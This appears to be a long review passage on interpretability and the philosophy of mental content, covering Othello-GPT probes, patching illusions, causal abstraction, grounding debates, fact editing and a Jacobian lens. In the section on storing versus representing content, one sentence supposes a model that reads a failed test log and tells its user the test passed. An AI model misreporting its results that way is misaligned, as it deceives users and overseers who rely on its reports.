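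To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues picked a square and a new state for it, such as black instead of white for the disc on E6. They used gradient descent to adjust the activation at the latest move until the probe classified the square as having the new state. Then they ran the next layer and adjusted its activation too, and so on up to the last layer. A single adjustment wasn't enough because attention heads kept bringing in information from earlier positions, which still reflected the original board, and the next layer would restore the disc's old colour.

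They compared the model's highest-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. For 1,000 altered boards that could occur in a legal game, the average number of errors was 2.68 without the intervention and 0.12 with it. For another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The impossible boards are the stronger test because no sequence of moves leads to them, so a model that had only learned which moves tend to follow which sequences would have no basis for predicting the legal moves.

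Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reanalysed the same trained model and found a linear one by labelling discs as "mine" or "theirs", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, instead of black or white. With these labels, linear probes could read the board, and adding simple directions to the activations could change the model's predicted moves.

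The labels made such a difference because the players alternate, so "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. Working out a disc's colour from "mine" requires combining it with whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot do this because the answer depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe could do the conversion itself, which made the representation look more complicated than it was. Their interventions still worked. Controlling a model through a representation is therefore good evidence that the model uses the information, but weaker evidence about the form the information takes.

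Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the result to seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They found that the models learned the layout of the board and that their board features were very similar, which they regard as considerably stronger evidence than that of the earlier studies. The finding makes it less likely that Othello-GPT was a fluke, but similarity between models doesn't show that any of them uses what it has encoded.

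Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a trained model relies on when it learns a new task. Their "inductive bias probe" trains the model further on small artificial tasks whose right answers depend only on the true state of the world, such as the Othello board. A model that relies on that state should treat two move sequences alike if they lead to the same board and differently if they lead to different boards. Their Othello models instead tended to group together different boards that had the same legal next moves. A model trained on planetary orbits predicted the orbits well but did not apply Newton's laws when it was adapted to predict forces.

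This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that changing the encoded board changes the predicted moves. But they scored their interventions by legal moves, so they couldn't have detected whether the model distinguishes between boards that have the same legal moves. A model that uses a representation for one task may not use it for another.

### Dormant directions

The toy network can also show how an intervention misleads. Add a third unit, *c*, which is 0 on every sentence but has a large output weight:

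*y* = 3*a* + 0*b* + 6*c*

Steering a singular sentence by adding 1 to *c* moves the output from −3 to 3, which is the output for a plural. Yet *c* has no part in how the network normally handles number, because it never changes. Steering shows what the later layers would do if a direction took a certain value, but not whether it ever takes that value in normal operation. Harding has a related worry that an intervention may push an activation so far outside its usual range that the later layers behave strangely, especially if there are many of them. To follow the effect layer by layer, she suggests using the model's own output step to convert the state after each later layer directly into a prediction.

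Patching seems safer because it uses values that the network has produced itself. But this protection can fail when the patch covers only one direction of an activation. Take a singular sentence, where *a* and *b* are −1 and *c* is 0, and a plural one, where *a* and *b* are 1 and *c* is 0. Now patch along the direction that gives *b* and *c* equal weight. The sum *b* + *c* is −1 for the singular sentence and 1 for the plural one. To close this gap of 2 without moving in any other direction, the patch has to add 1 to *b* and 1 to *c*. The patched state is *a* = −1, *b* = 0, *c* = 1, and the output is

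*y* = −3 + 0 + 6 = 3

which is exactly the output for the plural sentence. The reverse swap works just as well, so this direction gets a perfect interchange score. But patching *b* alone does nothing, because its output weight is zero, and patching *c* alone does nothing, because it is 0 in both sentences. The patch has turned a difference that the network ignores into a change in a unit that it normally leaves idle.

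Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) called this an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under that definition. We can settle the toy case by noticing that *c* is never 1 in normal operation. A real model is harder, because almost any partial patch creates a combination of values that the network has never produced before. Researchers have to judge how unusual a combination can be before the result stops being informative.

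### Matching any network to any algorithm

Distributed alignment search trains a rotation, which is a linear map, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the method can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. The proof needs five assumptions:

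- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are suitably ordered, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved the assumption about different inputs for the final vectors of transformers. Together with the assumption about outputs, it explains why the result holds. If each state comes from only one input, an unrestricted map can compute the algorithm's output after any swap, then return a state that makes the network produce that output. The map carries out the algorithm, and the network only needs to be able to produce each output.

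Sutter and colleagues also tested this in practice. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, which had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". Only the two largest models learned the task. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order in which the names appeared. With a powerful nonlinear map, they reached an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent on models with random weights. The largest model began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map achieved near-perfect scores throughout training. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only once it was fully trained.

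A perfect score on a random network shows the same problem that Hewitt and Liang found with powerful probes, in which researchers attribute to the network what the tool itself computes. Patching was supposed to avoid this by testing the network's behaviour, but once researchers train the map that determines what to patch, they again have to decide how powerful it may be. Sutter and colleagues don't claim to have a general answer. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to think that the relevant properties are linearly encoded, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity.

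The maps seem less powerful in practice than in theory. One algorithm for a version of the matching task copied the first object into an internal variable, and its score stayed at about 50 per cent even with the nonlinear maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps' limited capacity. Accuracy was also low when they tested the maps for the sentence task on names that hadn't appeared in training.

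Geiger and colleagues reply that not every implementation is a good explanation. They accept the theorem, and they accept that in a minimal sense the network implements all of these algorithms, since each map gives real control over its outputs. But they argue that people usually want an explanation that generalises, one that helps predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. If a child has learned to compare pairs of faces by the three-step algorithm, she should also manage pairs of arrows once she can tell up from down. An explanation that depends on a contrived map gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how a model would behave on variants of a task, such as the same price comparison in a different currency.

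This is a good reply, but accepting it means giving up the idea that a high interchange score is enough. Requiring linear maps and new inputs still wouldn't catch every mistake, because the misleading patch in the toy network is linear and works on every sentence. To rule it out, one has to check which states the network reaches when nobody intervenes.

Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that misrepresentation poses a further problem. Suppose a network follows the three-step algorithm except that it treats one pair of different shapes as matching, and so gives a wrong answer. The network seems to misrepresent those shapes, but a second algorithm, with this exception written into its definition of "matching", would fit the network perfectly, and by that standard it has made no error. Calling the answer a mistake means preferring the simpler algorithm even though it fits the network less well.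 Geiger and colleagues suggest that this preference may be justified because the simpler algorithm predicts new behaviour better, or because the larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it.

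## What makes an internal state about one thing rather than another

A model that takes in both text and images might have a direction in its residual stream that responds to cats. The word "cat", photographs of cats, and passages about cats that never use the word, such as "it purred and jumped off the windowsill", all produce a high value on this direction. Occasionally a photograph of a fox at dusk does too. If a simple probe can detect cats from this direction, and changing the value changes what the model writes, most researchers would say that the direction represents cats. But the same evidence fits other contents, and whether the response to the fox is a mistake depends on which content the direction has.

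| Candidate content | Is the high value for the fox a mistake? |
|---|---|
| There is a cat here | Yes |
| There is a cat here, or a fox in poor light | No |
| There is something cat-shaped here | No |
| These pixels or words are of a kind that cats often give rise to | No |
| The next token is likely to be cat-related | Only if the text that follows isn't about cats |

If the photographer also mistook the fox for a cat and captioned the picture "next door's cat", a state that means *there is a cat here* is false, but a state that predicts cat-related words is correct.

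Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem, from 1987, is the difficulty of explaining why a state means "cat" rather than "cat or fox in poor light". If a state means whatever causes it, and a fox in poor light triggers it, then such foxes are part of what it means and the state is correct. The same reasoning applies to anything else that triggers the state, so it could never be in error. A theory of content needs a principled way to distinguish causes that are part of the content from causes that produce errors.

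Landau and Keren point out that a similar difficulty arises along the causal chain. A cat reflects light onto a camera's sensor, the sensor produces pixel values, and these determine the activation. Every link in the chain correlates with the activation, so correlation is no reason to say that the activation is about the cat rather than the pixels. More probing would not help by itself. A researcher who tried photographs of toy cats, lynxes and cat-shaped cushions would learn more about what causes a high activation, but not which of those activations are errors.

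### Causes

In 1981, Fred Dretske tried to handle cases like the fox by proposing that a state gets its content from what it carries information about during a learning period, and that only later triggerings can be mistakes. If only cats produced the high value while the model was learning, the state means *cat*, and a high value produced by a fox afterwards is an error. Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of learning in a person, and that a fox at dusk would also have triggered the state during the learning period if one had appeared.

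Dretske's theory can avoid the objection about dates when it is applied to neural networks, because their training stops at a known step. A researcher can test the objection about foxes that never turned up by showing photographs of foxes at dusk to a copy of the model saved halfway through training. If the value is already high, the state was never sensitive to cats alone, and it was only luck that the training data contained no foxes.

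In Fodor's own theory, a state is about the cause that its other causes depend on. Foxes trigger the state only because cats do and foxes look like cats in poor light. If cats stopped triggering it, foxes would stop too, but cats could still trigger it if foxes did not. Fodor took this one-way dependence to show that the state is about cats. Researchers could test for it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They would train one copy until cats no longer produce the high value, then check its response to foxes, and do the reverse with another copy. The result might be a problem for Fodor's theory, because if the model detects both animals by their pointed ears, removing either response may also remove the other, and the dependence would then not be one-way.

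A model trained only on text is a harder case, because cats affect it only through what people write. If words about cats stopped producing the high value, cats would have no effect on the direction. But if people went on writing about cats after the last one had died, the words would still produce it. This dependence seems to suggest that the direction is about the words rather than cats. A defender of Fodor could reply that no fixed list of words produces the high value, since endlessly many different passages do, and that all these passages have in common is that they concern cats.

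### What training selected for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why hearts persisted. Teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan helped develop in the 1980s, explain content in terms of such functions. A state represents whatever its function is to track, or to enable the rest of the system to respond to. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of neurons in the visual cortex that evolved to detect edges. If such a neuron fires when there is no edge, it still means *edge*, so it misrepresents the scene.

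Language models did not evolve, so a theory that requires biological evolution for content would imply that they have none. Landau and Keren approach this through Swampman, Donald Davidson's thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact duplicate of a man, but without his history. The philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but thinks they would acquire some as Swampman learned from feedback and developed stable patterns of success and failure. If learning can supply functions as evolution does, then a neural network can get its functions from training.

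If Shea is right, interpretability measurements on a finished network can't settle what its states represent without evidence about how the network came to be that way. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of the cat model, the resulting network would give the same results as the trained model under every probe and intervention, but on Shea's view its states would have no settled content.

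Researchers could collect such evidence by taking copies of the model saved at different stages of training, deleting the cat direction from each, and checking which training examples the model then predicts less well. If its predictions get worse for texts and photographs involving cats but not for those involving foxes, training preserved the direction because of how it responds to cats, and its response to a fox is a mistake. But if the people who captioned the training photographs often mistook foxes for cats, responding to foxes would have helped the model predict the captions, and it would be much harder to call that response a malfunction.

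Even a perfect record of training would not settle whether a state represents cats, cat-like pixels or cat-related text, because whenever tracking cats improved the predictions, tracking the pixels or text did too. The dispute over whether a state in the frog's brain represents food or just small moving objects is the same problem, with evolution in place of training.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects another part of Shea's theory, the link between representing correctly and succeeding. A traveller who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round and makes only half the turns it indicates will reliably get lost, but she still has a map of Toronto. Yetman therefore requires that a representation enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt, but the behaviour need not succeed. The state must also carry information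 that the system can exploit, and it must help cause the behaviour.

These conditions rule out some contents. The map carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but nothing the traveller does is related to ink, so the map doesn't represent the ink. The conditions don't settle whether a model's internal state is about cats or about cat-related text, because what the model writes is related to both. Yetman leaves open whether language models represent the world or only features of text.

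### Position in a structure

According to structural theories of content, a state gets its content from its position among other states, in an arrangement that mirrors relations in the world. Similarly, distances between dots on a street map correspond to distances between places. Red is more similar to orange than to green, and a model's vectors for the three colour words may show the same pattern. In the cat model, states for cats might lie closer to states for lynxes than to states for lorries. An error is then a mismatch between the arrangement of states and the relations in the world, as when the state for a fox lies among those for domestic cats.

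Arrangements can resemble one another by chance, or without affecting what a system does. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, therefore holds that a relation between two vehicles represents a relation between two things only if the system has an operation that exploits the relation between the vehicles. Attention heads have such an operation. They compute dot products between vectors at different token positions, so the relation between two vectors affects what the head moves from one position to another. Recurrent networks, an older design, compress everything read so far into a single vector and have no operation that compares one word's vector with another's. Mallory would say that their states can have an analogue format, in which the arrangement mirrors something in the world, but that this is not structural representation without the operation. The philosopher Corey Maley denies that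 analogue and structural representation are different kinds.

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) reported the best-known maps inside language models. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark studied Meta's Llama 2 models, which had learned from text alone. They gave the models the names of places around the world, in the United States and in New York City, recorded the activations at the end of each name, and fitted linear regressions to predict latitude and longitude from those activations. When they plotted the predictions for names they had not used for fitting, the continents were recognisable. The same method recovered dates for historical figures, artworks and news headlines.

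Like any successful probe, this one doesn't show that the model uses the layout. The layout is also partly a product of the regression, which found the two dimensions, among thousands, that best match north–south and east–west. Applying Mallory's requirement would take an intervention, such as moving the state for Lyon towards the state for Oslo and checking whether the model's answers about which cities are nearby change accordingly.

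The map also doesn't settle whether the states are about places or texts. Writers tend to mention neighbouring towns together, so a model that tracked only which names occur in similar passages could produce a similar layout. The distances on the map also can't determine which end is north, because turning the map upside down preserves them all.

In a 2022 experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, Patel and Pavlick built small grid worlds out of text characters and showed GPT-3 how direction words applied to a few positions. The model could then apply direction words it had not been shown, even in rotated worlds. It had learned how the directions relate to each other, but the examples in the prompt determined which way each word pointed. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that indefinitely many networks of representations are internally coherent, so something besides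 coherence must pick out the one that fits our world.

### Role in an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard try to explain a state's content by what the state does. In their algorithm for judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, the variable *B*₂ records whether the second pair matches. Geiger and colleagues suggest that if a child follows this algorithm with pictures of faces, the brain state that plays the role of *B*₂ means something like "those two faces have the same expression". The brain state inherits this content from the variable.

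Suppose the cat model is given a photograph of an animal and must name a suitable food. One possible algorithm identifies the kind of animal, looks up its diet and names something from it. To test whether the model works this way, a researcher would swap in the internal state produced by a photograph of a rabbit and check whether the answer changes from fish to hay. If such swaps change the answer as predicted, the state plays the role of the algorithm's variable for the kind of animal. When the model then recommends cat food for the fox, it has misidentified the animal, and Harding's correction test would check whether correcting the state also corrects the answer.

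Testing new inputs can show that a state's content is narrower than it first seemed. Geiger and colleagues conclude that if the child succeeds with faces but fails with arrows she can tell apart, her state represented, at best, sameness within a limited domain. If the swap in the cat model works for photographs but not for written descriptions, *cat in a picture* is a better candidate for the content than *cat*.

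Geiger and colleagues openly assume that the inputs and outputs already have contents, and their account explains only how the states in between get theirs. This is reasonable for the child, since she sees the faces. But a language model's inputs are tokens and its outputs are scores for tokens. If these are only about text, the states in between can only inherit contents about text.

### Content as a gloss

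Perhaps there is no deep fact about which row of the table is right. In her 2020 deflationary account, Frances Egan separates the mathematical function a mechanism computes from the everyday description researchers attach to it. The mechanism and the function are real. The description, which she calls a gloss, connects the mathematics to the question researchers want to answer, and a different question can call for a different gloss. Someone using the cat model to monitor a garden will say the direction represents cats and count the fox as an error. An engineer who wants to improve the model's captions may describe the same direction as a forecast of cat-related words. Andrew Richmond defends another deflationary view, which focuses on what talk of representation does for a science rather than on what representations are.

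On such a view, experiments can establish what the vehicle is, what operations write and read it, and what function those operations compute, but no experiment could show that one gloss is the true one. This explains why researchers work successfully without settling the disjunction problem. But if the model's error exists only relative to a researcher's purpose, it is harder to see how the error could explain what the model does when nobody is studying it.

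Even the vehicles may be less determinate than this view requires. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace (2025) argues that a realist about vehicles but not contents has to identify the same pattern of activity in different systems, and that it is unclear which measure should decide whether two patterns are the same.

### Whether a text predictor can get the world wrong

Several of these theories have trouble ruling out that a model's internal states are only about text. According to one objection, a next-token predictor can only be wrong about text. On this view, an error requires a standard, which must come from the system itself rather than from an onlooker. In pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to continue text, the only standard is the cross-entropy loss on the token that came next, which depends only on the text. For example, people often write that the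 colour red enrages bulls, though it doesn't. When a document repeats this myth, a model that continues "Bulls hate the colour" with "red" gets a low loss and would get a high one for a more accurate prediction, so it has made no mistake by its own standard.

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reaches a similar conclusion about the trained model as a whole by comparing it with maps. Someone who uses a map of Lisbon to get around Brussels is misusing the map, but the map doesn't misrepresent Brussels. Ruyant argues that what a map represents depends on norms for its proper use, which its makers or an established practice can set. The makers of a language model filter its training texts for quality and then fine-tune it to give acceptable answers, so Ruyant concludes that the model represents a class of appropriate texts rather than the world directly.

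*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that the words a language model produces have no meaning. The same words can express different things on different occasions, so a speaker's intentions must determine which meaning they have, and the paper argues that language models lack the necessary intentions. It also claims that models trained only on text have no information about the things that words refer to.

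Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that last claim. They start from a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which two castaways on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. It has never encountered a coconut, and its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the people who read them.

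They first argue that the octopus lacks referential grounding, a connection between a representation and the thing in the world that it is about. Linking its signals to images, other signals, a database or an understanding shared with another speaker would not be enough, because each of these only links representations to more representations. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with this step but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

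According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a state has referential grounding if it carries information about something in the world and if evolution, learning or training selected it because it carries that information. They argue that language models can meet the first condition because people write about a world they perceive and act in, so their texts carry information about it. Models get this information indirectly, as most people do when they learn about quarks and ancient cities.

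Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine devices that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. This model would have far more information about the world than a language model does, but it too would have only recordings that other beings produced. They conclude that the two models differ in degree, and that adding images or a body doesn't supply grounding by itself. A model that takes in pixels may represent only patterns of pixels, unless training selected its states for tracking something beyond them.

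Their main argument that models meet the selection condition concerns fine-tuning. After pre-training, developers train chatbots further on judgements about which of two answers is better, based partly on factual accuracy. This process tends to preserve states that help the model give accurate answers, so those states acquire the function of tracking the facts. When a fine-tuned model asserts the myth about bulls, one of these states has failed to perform its function, so the model has misrepresented bulls. A model that often gets things wrong can still have such states, because a state's function depends on what training selected it for.

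Their argument about pre-training is more tentative. There are vastly more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising the descriptions. They see Othello-GPT as an example, since tracking the board helped it predict legal moves. They expect models to track situations only in limited domains where prediction gives the right kind of learning signal, and note that games have fixed rules and a clear set of positions, unlike most of what people write about.

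Both sides can agree that a model learns from text and that the text carries information about the world. They disagree about whether training preserved a state because it correlated with the world or because it correlated with the text. In Othello-GPT's training games, a correct record of the board always went together with correct predictions, so training did not favour one correlation over the other. Vafa, Chang and colleagues later found that their Othello models tended to group together different boards with the same legal next moves, which is some evidence that the models were tracking what mattered for the next token rather than the full board. In the case of the myth about bulls, the text differs from the facts, and pre-training favours a state that matches the text.

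Fine-tuning helps to ground a model's states in facts, but it is open to a similar objection, because the raters who compare answers reward what they believe to be accurate. If they believe a popular myth, training favours the state that matches their belief. A defender of grounding can reply that raters usually know the subject or can look it up, so their approval selects for states that track facts. This reply is much stronger for capital cities than for obscure or disputed questions, so a model's states may track facts on some subjects and raters' beliefs on others.

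Robots can be trained on outcomes directly, without a rater judging what they do. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent models that learn from images, language and movements together, so that training selects some of their states for helping to bring about certain results in the world. Suppose training rewards a robot controlled by such a model for keeping a cat fed, as measured by the cat's weight. If the robot puts the food out for a fox, it has failed by the standard of its training, regardless of how anyone describes what happened.

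*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière deliberately set understanding aside and claim only that some internal states are about the world. They also allow that the contents of these states may be alien. The cat direction might track something that matters for prediction but has no name in any human language, in which case every row of the table would be wrong.

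### Agreement between models

In The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues treat agreement between separately trained models as a sign that the models are converging on the structure of the world. To test this, researchers have to define what counts as the same organisation, and the results depend heavily on the measure they use. This is Mace's problem about vehicles again.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which the usual scores favour larger models. One comes from width, the number of values in an activation vector. Several common measures compare two models through a table of how each dimension of one varies with each dimension of the other. Even if the two sets of activations are completely unrelated, the squared entries of this table have an expected sum, under simple assumptions, of

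*d*₁*d*₂ / (*n* − 1)

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the widths and *n* is the number of inputs. With 1,001 inputs and two models of width 1,000, the sum is 1,000. If both models are twice as wide, it is 4,000. The final scores adjust for part of this growth, but a chance similarity of roughly width divided by *n* remains.

Depth has a similar effect. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 30-layer models give 900 comparisons and two 60-layer models give 3,600, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

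To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle one model's inputs, so that its activation for a picture of a cat might be paired with the other model's activation for a sentence about a bridge. They repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, on many such shuffles to see what scores arise by chance. They then set a threshold from the shuffled scores, count any real score that doesn't exceed it as zero, and rescale the rest so that perfect agreement is still 1.

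After this correction, the apparent convergence largely disappeared in measures that compare the overall arrangement. But the overlap between models' nearest neighbours remained significant, even between models of images and models of text. To measure this overlap, researchers find each input's *k* nearest neighbours in each of two models and count how many the two lists share. The share expected by chance is only *k*/(*n* − 1) for *n* inputs, however wide the models are. For 10 neighbours among 1,001 inputs, that is 1 per cent. Inputs near each other in one model tended to be near each other in the other, but the distances between them did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

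*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports a compatible result for 204 pairs of models. The paper varies how much two models' similarity scores for the same two items can differ and still count as agreeing. As the permitted difference shrinks from 1 to 0.0001, the corrected agreement falls substantially, both among near neighbours and in a sparse network of links across the whole set of inputs.

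Landau and Keren's objection would stand even if the original result had held up. Suppose two image models both group the fox at dusk with cats. Either both have made the same mistake, or both have states that mean *cat or fox in poor light* and neither is mistaken. The similarity scores are the same either way. Huh and colleagues compare their proposal to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories progressively reveal the structure of the world. But scientific theories make claims that can turn out to be false, whereas an alignment score doesn't establish what would make a model's state false.

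Agreement between an image model and a text model is relevant to the dispute about grounding because it is evidence that what people write preserves some of the same structure as what cameras record, as Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition requires. It isn't evidence about their second condition, because the scores don't reflect why training preserved a state. Landau and Keren recommend studying models as they perform particular tasks, to find out which states matter, which later parts of the network use them, and how they contribute to success and failure.

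## Storing something, representing it now, and undergoing it

Researchers can agree on what an internal state is about but disagree about what the model is doing with that content. A language model's weights may hold the fact that spiders have eight legs, so that it would answer correctly if asked. When the model works out the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", a representation of spiders is active in its residual stream, although the prompt doesn't contain the word "spider". Representing a spider is clearly different from being one, but people do confuse representing deception or fear with deceiving or being afraid, because a model could conceivably be in those states. The same "deception" feature could be highly active when a model reads the log of a failed test and tells its user that the test passed, and when it summarises a report of a fraud trial. The model may be deceiving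 its user in the first case, but it is not deceiving anyone in the second.

### Facts in the weights

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues tried to find where GPT-2 XL stores facts. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name until the model no longer gave that answer. Then they restored the original value of one internal state at a time and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered. Restoring feed-forward outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, had a large effect.

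They next tried to rewrite single facts in those layers. A feed-forward block ends with a weight matrix *W*, which they treated as a lookup table. A vector *k* that stands for the subject retrieves a vector *Wk* that carries facts about it. To make *k* retrieve a new vector *v* instead, one can add a correction to the matrix:

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*) *k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying the edited weight matrix *W*′ by the key vector *k* gives exactly the new value *v*, while any vector at right angles to *k* gives the same result as before. The ROME method uses a weighted version of this edit that disturbs other associations less. In its best-known example, the edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such an edit changes a standing state of the model, because it affects answers to prompts that nobody has typed yet.

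In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues tested whether these edits worked because the tracing had found where the facts were stored. For many facts, they compared how strongly the tracing pointed to a layer with how well an edit to that layer worked, and found almost no relationship. They could often change a fact by editing layers that the tracing had not pointed to. One explanation is that tracing is meant to find the states that carry the answer in normal operation, whereas an edit only has to write a strong enough new answer into the residual stream at some point before the output. Edits to many different layers can do that, so a successful edit is poor evidence about where the old fact was stored.

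Meng and others soon extended the method to edit thousands of facts at once by spreading the changes over several layers. But an edit may change only one of the model's answers, and not what it knows. If the model has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it should also place the tower in Italy. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested such consequences in 2023 and found that editing methods often failed to produce them. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better, although this changes only the model's activations and not its weights.

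Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, describes how a stored fact becomes active in the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited to one of its studies. His example is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the model combines the current word with the previous one and uses the combination to retrieve what the feed-forward layers store about him. This retrieves basketball, along with Chicago and other facts, before the prompt has mentioned sport. At the word "of", later layers then select the relevant fact. So a fact can be active at "Jordan" even if it is irrelevant to the next word, and it may never affect the text if the sentence moves on to something else.

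### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It is a method for finding contents that a model could put into words, whether or not it does.

The method starts with a very small change to the residual stream vector at one layer and token position. This change alters the final layer's vectors at the same position and at later ones. A table called a Jacobian matrix records how fast each number in a final vector changes as each number in the earlier layer's vector changes.

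A Jacobian computed on a single prompt mixes the general effect of a state with its effect in that context. In a spelling exercise, for example, a state about spiders might mainly raise the score for the letter "s". Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over positions and over a thousand prompts of ordinary text, which gives one matrix for each layer:

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*), for all positions *t*′ ≥ *t*

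To read an activation *h* on a new prompt, they multiply it by *J* and apply the model's own output step:

lens(*h*) = softmax( *U* · norm(*Jh*) )

Here "norm" rescales the vector, *U* turns it into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that this activation would make the model more likely, on average, to produce now or later. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J*. It works well in the last few layers but less reliably in earlier ones, where the model uses a different format.

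The lens also gives every token a direction *v* at each layer, so researchers can exchange one content for another. Suppose an activation has a coordinate of 5 along the "spider" direction and 1 along "ant". Swapping the coordinates gives

*h*′ = *h* − 4*v*_spider + 4*v*_ant

and leaves everything outside those two directions as it was.

Gurnee and colleagues call the contents that the lens picks out the J-space. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the tokens' directions can span the whole residual stream. By definition, an activation's J-space part combines only a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. This part never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

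The lens can only identify concepts that a single token can name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Its output is also a list without grammar, so if "spider", "legs" and "eight" all rank highly, the list doesn't show how the model relates them, or whether it represents the proposition that spiders have eight legs.

### Report, control, reasoning and reuse

Most of the tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked highly in the lens, and when the researchers replaced it with "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". This result alone is unsurprising, because the researchers had selected the directions by their effect on future words.

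A more informative test compares the J-space with the rest of the activation. The researchers derived a vector for each concept without the lens, by recording the activation when the model was about to answer "Tell me about" that concept and subtracting an average for other concepts. They then split each vector into the part inside the J-space, which held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new answer among the model's top five in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5 per cent, and in none when they held the relevant J-space coordinates at their normal values. So most of what the model encodes about a concept contributes little to its ability to name that concept on request.

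To test deliberate control, researchers asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" was the lens's top word at a range of layers. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote only the sentence. A concept appeared less when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to think about it, but more than when it was given no instruction. "Control" may be too strong a word for some of this, since merely mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. Mere mention doesn't explain the arithmetic result, because the prompt contained neither nine nor seven.

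A test of silent reasoning reused the example of the animal that spins webs. Replacing the unspoken "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 legs to 6. Across 50 questions with one unspoken step, such swaps made the matching answer the model's first choice 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answers. This suggests that the animal swap changed a step of reasoning. If it had inserted the answer instead, because the "ant" direction contained some of the direction for "6", both swaps should have taken effect at about the same depth. The researchers also tested whether the J-space was special here, using 90 questions and representations of the unspoken step found without the lens. Swapping the part inside the J-space redirected the answer in 61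 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when they held the relevant J-space coordinates fixed.

Flexible reuse requires several operations to be able to draw on the same content. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent when asked for them. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 swaps made the expected answer the model's first choice, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present along its lens direction, so the model may have been using a representation that the lens couldn't find. It may also do some of these computations elsewhere.

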